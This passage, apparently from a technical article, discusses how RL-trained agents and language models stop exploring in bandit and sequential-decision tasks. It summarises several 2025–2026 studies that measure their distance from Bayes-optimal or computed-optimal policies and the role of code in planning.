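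**Changing the discount or penalty.** Retraining with a different discount changes the noise in the updates as well as the objective, so either could cause a higher reward. If we already have a better policy, we can avoid retraining by scoring both policies on the training objective. With a discount factor of 0.5, never testing scores 0.999 and testing first scores 0.949, so the algorithm has found the policy its objective favours, and the lost reward is an objective loss. With a factor of 0.9, never testing scores 3.26 and testing first scores 3.88, so the objective can't explain why an agent never tests. The same comparison works for a penalty on leaving a reference policy.

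**Adding fresh tasks.** A policy that does much better on its training tasks than on new ones has fitted features of the training sample. A training average clearly above the Bayes-optimal value, like the memorising agent's 6.5, is a warning even without a test on new tasks, since no policy can beat that value on average without knowing something about the particular tasks. If the policy scores about the same on training and new tasks, memorisation is unlikely, but both samples may lack the same rare tasks. If adding tasks raises the reward, a control run should spend the same number of additional games on the old tasks, because the improvement may come from longer training.

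On a small problem, we can teach a network the Bayes-optimal policy by imitation and then switch to the ordinary training algorithm. If the policy stays optimal, the algorithm can keep the best policy but could not find it from random weights, which is a search loss. If the policy drifts away, the objective or the training sample may favour another policy, or noisy updates may have moved it. A critic with random weights can also ruin a good policy in the first few updates, so the designer should train the critic before letting the policy update.

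A policy can also appear not to change because it is changing very slowly. Suppose a network that tests 99 per cent of the time and responds correctly is then trained with a discount factor of 0.5, under which never testing is better. With exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.1, its chance of testing is still 98.7 per cent after 5,000 updates and takes about 21,500 to fall to one half. A more reliable check is to start the policy slightly away from the optimum and see whether it returns.

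Correcting one fault may be necessary even if it has no effect by itself, because a second fault can hide the benefit. For example, if a network has no memory and is trained with a discount factor of 0.5, correcting either fault alone leaves the score at 5.0, but correcting both raises it to 6.15.

### Language models that stop exploring

Language models are useful for these tests because researchers can show them a bandit as text and read the reasoning they write before each choice. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied Google's Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on bandits with up to 20 arms and 50 pulls.

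The models settled too early on the best arm they had tried, which Schmied and colleagues call greediness. With ten arms, the smallest model tried 40 per cent of them on average and the two larger ones tried 65 per cent. They tried hardly any new arms after the tenth pull. Without written reasoning, all three models tried only about 25 per cent of the arms.

The smallest model also tended to repeat whatever action appeared most often in its history, even when the reward was low. When Schmied and colleagues gave the models histories containing many repeats, the smallest chose the most frequent action 96 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent for the largest.

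For the third problem, a gap between knowing and doing, they told the largest model to work through UCB, the rule based on optimistic estimates. In 87 per cent of cases, its calculations identified the right arm. But among those cases it chose that arm only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it took the best-looking arm among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64 per cent.)

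Trying only a few arms can be Bayes-optimal. Suppose the ten-pull game had ten untested arms, each with a 0.3 chance of always giving a reward of 1. The Bayes-optimal policy would test them one at a time until it found a rewarding arm, and would try only about three on average. UCB normally starts by trying every arm once, which takes 20 of the 50 pulls in the largest bandits here. Schmied and colleagues treat UCB as optimal, yet their two larger models had lower regret than UCB with 20 arms, which they attribute to the short game. A Bayes-optimal policy plans for the game's fixed length, so UCB is the wrong upper limit for these games. The knowing–doing figures measure failure to follow UCB, and may therefore overstate the lost reward.

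Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models with reinforcement learning on the bandits' rewards, and regret fell for both. The smallest model tried fewer arms after 10,000 updates than at the start, but 12 per cent more after 30,000. In the earlier calculation for the ten-pull game, the chance of testing also dipped and then recovered, though one such curve could have other explanations.

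Several further experiments help explain the remaining shortfall. When every arm received one pull at the start, the 27-billion-parameter model came close to UCB even without this training. It could use the information it had well enough, so most of its loss came from not gathering more. A training bonus of 1 point for each untried arm raised the share of arms tried from 50 to 70 per cent and lowered regret. Models that imitated UCB's choices reached about the same regret as UCB, so a lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the weaker results of reward training.

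These experiments don't separate all the sources of loss. The training objective included a penalty for diverging from the original model, and the training games came from a pool of only 512 bandits. Doubling the number of words the smallest model could write before each choice brought it level with the trained 9-billion-parameter model. The smallest model may have needed more computation per action, or longer reasoning may have produced more varied behaviour for it to learn from.

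### When greedy play earns as much

*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of training Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on five-armed bandits. Some models learned from the bandit's payouts, some from a less noisy reward based on the chosen arm's true average, and some from a reward of 1 for choosing the same arm as UCB. Others had supervised training on worked UCB calculations.

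Training games had 50 pulls and test games had 300. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter models on bandits with bell-shaped noise. The last column counts the test games, out of 64, in which the agent never chose the best arm from pull 50 onwards.

| Agent | Average reward over 50 pulls | Average reward over 300 pulls | Games that abandoned the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the best average so far | 0.91 | 1.01 | 16 |
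| UCB | 0.91 | 1.04 | 2 |
| Posterior sampling | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Qwen before training | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0 |
| Trained on payouts | 0.81 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Trained on the less noisy reward | 0.84 | 1.01 | 2 |
| Supervised training on UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 4 |
| Rewarded for matching UCB | 0.92 | 1.05 | 5 |

The top row shows most clearly how average reward can mislead. A rule that hardly explores earned as much as UCB over 50 pulls and nearly as much over 300, although it permanently stopped pulling the best arm in a quarter of its games.

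Chen and colleagues conclude that training makes agents greedier and more likely to give up exploring. Every trained agent abandoned the best arm at least once, while the original model never did. But the trained agents differed from UCB by only a few games, and the one trained on payouts abandoned the best arm less often than UCB did. The original model also earned much less reward.

An optimal agent stops testing arms near the end of a 50-pull game, so agents trained on that game could give up the best arm and still be Bayes-optimal for it. The same behaviour is a mistake when 250 pulls remain. Chen and colleagues did intend the agents to learn habits suited to longer play, since their algorithm imitated a continuing game by estimating the value of one further turn after the fiftieth.

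Their models' written reasoning shows one way in which exploration disappears. UCB adds a bonus to each arm's average payout. After t pulls in total, N of them on this arm, the bonus is

C · √(log t / N)

The model rewarded for matching UCB usually wrote log(N + 1) instead of log t. With C = 0.5, an arm tried once has a UCB bonus of 0.99 at pull 50 and 1.19 at pull 300, so UCB eventually tries it again. The model's formula keeps the bonus at 0.42, so the model may never retry an arm that starts badly. Earlier in training, the model wrote the correct formula but made arithmetic errors. Chen and colleagues suspect that the training algorithm failed to credit the right steps. As a game goes on, UCB mostly picks the arm with the best average, so a cruder rule gets nearly all of the reward for matching it.

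They also ran something close to the copying test described above. The 3-billion-parameter model did not improve when trained on the less noisy reward, but it did learn when the training signal came from a UCB teacher. So the small model could represent a better policy, but training on the game's own reward failed to find it.

### Imitating optimal play over longer horizons

In *Large Language Models for Sequential Decision-Making*, Zhang, Aghaei and Saghafian (2026) used supervised training and no reinforcement learning. In their main task, an agent stores energy on a scale from 0 to 9. Working earns a larger reward when the store is full but may drain it, and charging carries a small penalty. The chance p that an action changes the store varies between tasks. They trained Llama-2-7B, an older open model, to continue records of optimal play from up to 3,200 tasks. In each test, the prompt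 also contained two games played optimally on the same task.

The table gives the percentage of the optimal reward that each policy failed to earn, averaged over 100 new tasks.

| Steps per game | Random choices | Llama with the two examples only | Llama after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 57.6 | 15.9 | 3 |
| 10 | 49.6 | 31.1 | 15 |
| 15 | 46.4 | 43.2 | 15 |

The optimal reward here is that of a policy calculated separately for each task with p known, so it is an informed optimum. The percentages therefore include any loss from not knowing p. That loss may be small, because the agent always sees its energy level and the two examples reveal a good deal about p.

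At 15 steps, the shortfall fell from about 30 to 15 per cent as the number of training tasks rose from 100 to 3,200. The drop could reflect a smaller finite-task loss, more training updates, or both, because Zhang and colleagues went through the data three times whatever its size, so more tasks also meant more updates. The experiment has no control with the same number of updates on fewer tasks.

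Replacing the optimal examples in the prompt with games played at random raised the shortfall at five steps from about 3 to 20 per cent. Random games reveal p about as well as optimal ones, since nearly every action can change the store, so the model was probably copying the choices in the examples more than working out p and planning from it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a version with noisy readings of the energy level. When the readings are always correct, this should be the same problem as before, yet the shortfall at ten steps was about 9 per cent instead of 15. So a difference of a few points between these results may not mean that one task is harder than another.

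### Separating missing information from poor planning

Shen and colleagues built a test that comes close to supplying the belief. They start from a mathematical problem that a program can solve, such as deciding how much stock to order, and have a language model turn it into an environment with tools. The agent has to find the relevant numbers through the tools and make decisions over many steps. They made 3,300 of these environments and used some to train Qwen3.6-35B-A3B with GRPO.

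The study compared three versions of the same task for five families of problems. In the first, the whole problem is written out and the model gives a single answer. In the second, the agent acts step by step but sees all the numbers at the start. In the third, the agent acts step by step and must also find the numbers.

| Version of the task | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Written out in full | 0.962 | 0.992 |
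| Step by step, numbers given | 0.231 | 0.875 |
| Step by step, numbers hidden | 0.204 | 0.815 |

Giving the untrained agent the numbers raised its score by only 0.027, so missing information was a minor cause of its poor result. It didn't lack the mathematics either, because it could solve the written problem. Instead, it struggled to plan a series of decisions that constrain each other. In one seven-period task, it spent 27 of its 29 units of budget in the first three periods because it looked for the best choice in each period separately.

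After training, revealing the numbers raised the score by 0.060. The top score of 1 is for an agent that never has to look for the numbers. An agent without them has to spend some of its limited turns looking, so even a perfect one may not be able to close all of the remaining gap.

### Distance from the optimum without training on the task

Two other studies compare language models with an optimum but don't train them on the tasks. Their results show how well current models decide, but not what reward training on those tasks would produce.

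*AlgoWorlds* (Xu, Wang and Meng, 2026) tested seven models on 240 planning problems, such as assigning jobs to vehicles. Each model collected the facts by calling tools under a budget, then submitted one decision. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, found the exact optimum in 38.61 per cent of attempts, just ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.19 per cent.

GPT-5.6 Sol gathered enough information to determine the optimum in 89.86 per cent of its attempts, but in 58.42 per cent of those it submitted something else. No uncertainty about the task remained in those cases, so the model lost reward through poor planning. Unlike in the ten-pull game, collecting facts does not lower the final score, so an agent with enough facts can still reach the full-information optimum.

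Counting only exact optima makes the shortfall look larger than it is. On a scale where the optimum scores 1 and a reasonable but suboptimal decision scores 0, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.75. Results varied widely by type of problem. GPT-5.6 Sol always chose an optimal set of tickets to cover a list of requirements, but it chose an optimal transit route only 1.4 per cent of the time.

*Solving the Recurring Decisions of LLM Agents* (Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) simulated a coding agent whose moves each took some minutes of work. The researchers could score every decision exactly because they had set the probabilities themselves. When a language model chose each move, the agent took 32.2 to 33.0 minutes per task. The researchers then had the model only estimate the probabilities, and used a standard solver to compute a policy from its estimates. This policy took 29.9 minutes per task, the same as one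 computed from the true probabilities.

So the model's estimates were good enough, and the 8 to 10 per cent loss came from how it turned them into choices. Vatsa and Eiers point out that such a solution is optimal only for the states its designers chose. If those states leave out something that matters, the true optimum could be better still.

### When the model computes the policy

In results from August 2026, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol was essentially optimal on small queueing problems, which concern how to manage waiting lines, usually because it wrote a dynamic program. In AlgoWorlds, the same model could call tools for information but could not run code. The problems also differ, so we can't attribute the whole difference in performance to running code, but Xu and colleagues suggest that allowing it might raise the scores they reported.

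Computing a policy avoids several of the ways training fails. A dynamic program doesn't fall into the trap in the ten-pull game, because it values the test by assuming that every later choice will be the best one. The network also doesn't have to store the policy in its weights; it only has to be able to write the program. For the five-armed bandit with 50 pulls, a short program could compute the Bayes-optimal policy, which months of reward training might not find.

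But the program needs the task distribution, which an ordinary trained policy is never given. If the model has to estimate probabilities from data, a small sample can make those estimates wrong. Often this does little harm. For example, a program that took the chance of a paying arm to be 0.15 instead of 0.3 would still test at once, because any value above 1/11 leads to the same choice. Vatsa and Eiers prove a general version of this for final decisions with two possible hidden outcomes. They show that a wrong estimate does no harm unless a point where the best choice changes lies between it and the true value. Exact programs still cannot solve large problems.

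Access to code is also not enough by itself, because the model first has to treat the decisions as one problem. The models that Shen and colleagues tested could run Python, but in the seven-period task the untrained agent used it only to optimise one period at a time. Using the code tool more often explained 0.030 of a total improvement of 0.443 in the families where they could separate its effect.

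Carrying out a computed policy reliably can matter more than whether the policy is exactly optimal. Vatsa and Eiers also used a benchmark of simulated calls to a telephone company, where an agent has to find out why a customer's phone isn't working. On one set of 114 tasks, the open model Qwen3.8-27B solved 31 alone and 69 with the computed order of checks and the required procedures in its prompt. When a separate program carried out those steps and called the model only for other replies, the two together solved 102. They still solved 97 with the checks in random order, so most of the improvement came from reliably making every check rather than from finding the best order.

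When a model writes a program, the Bayes gap applies to the model, its code and the code's running time as a single policy. A gap near zero shows that this combination acts well, but not that reward training taught the network to explore. To find out whether it did, a designer should repeat the test without letting the model use code.

The dynamic program's answer also needs checking against the original problem. In the ten-pull game, if the model's state leaves out the belief, the program will run correctly but never test the unknown arm, which is also what happens with the shortcut of planning with a fixed belief.
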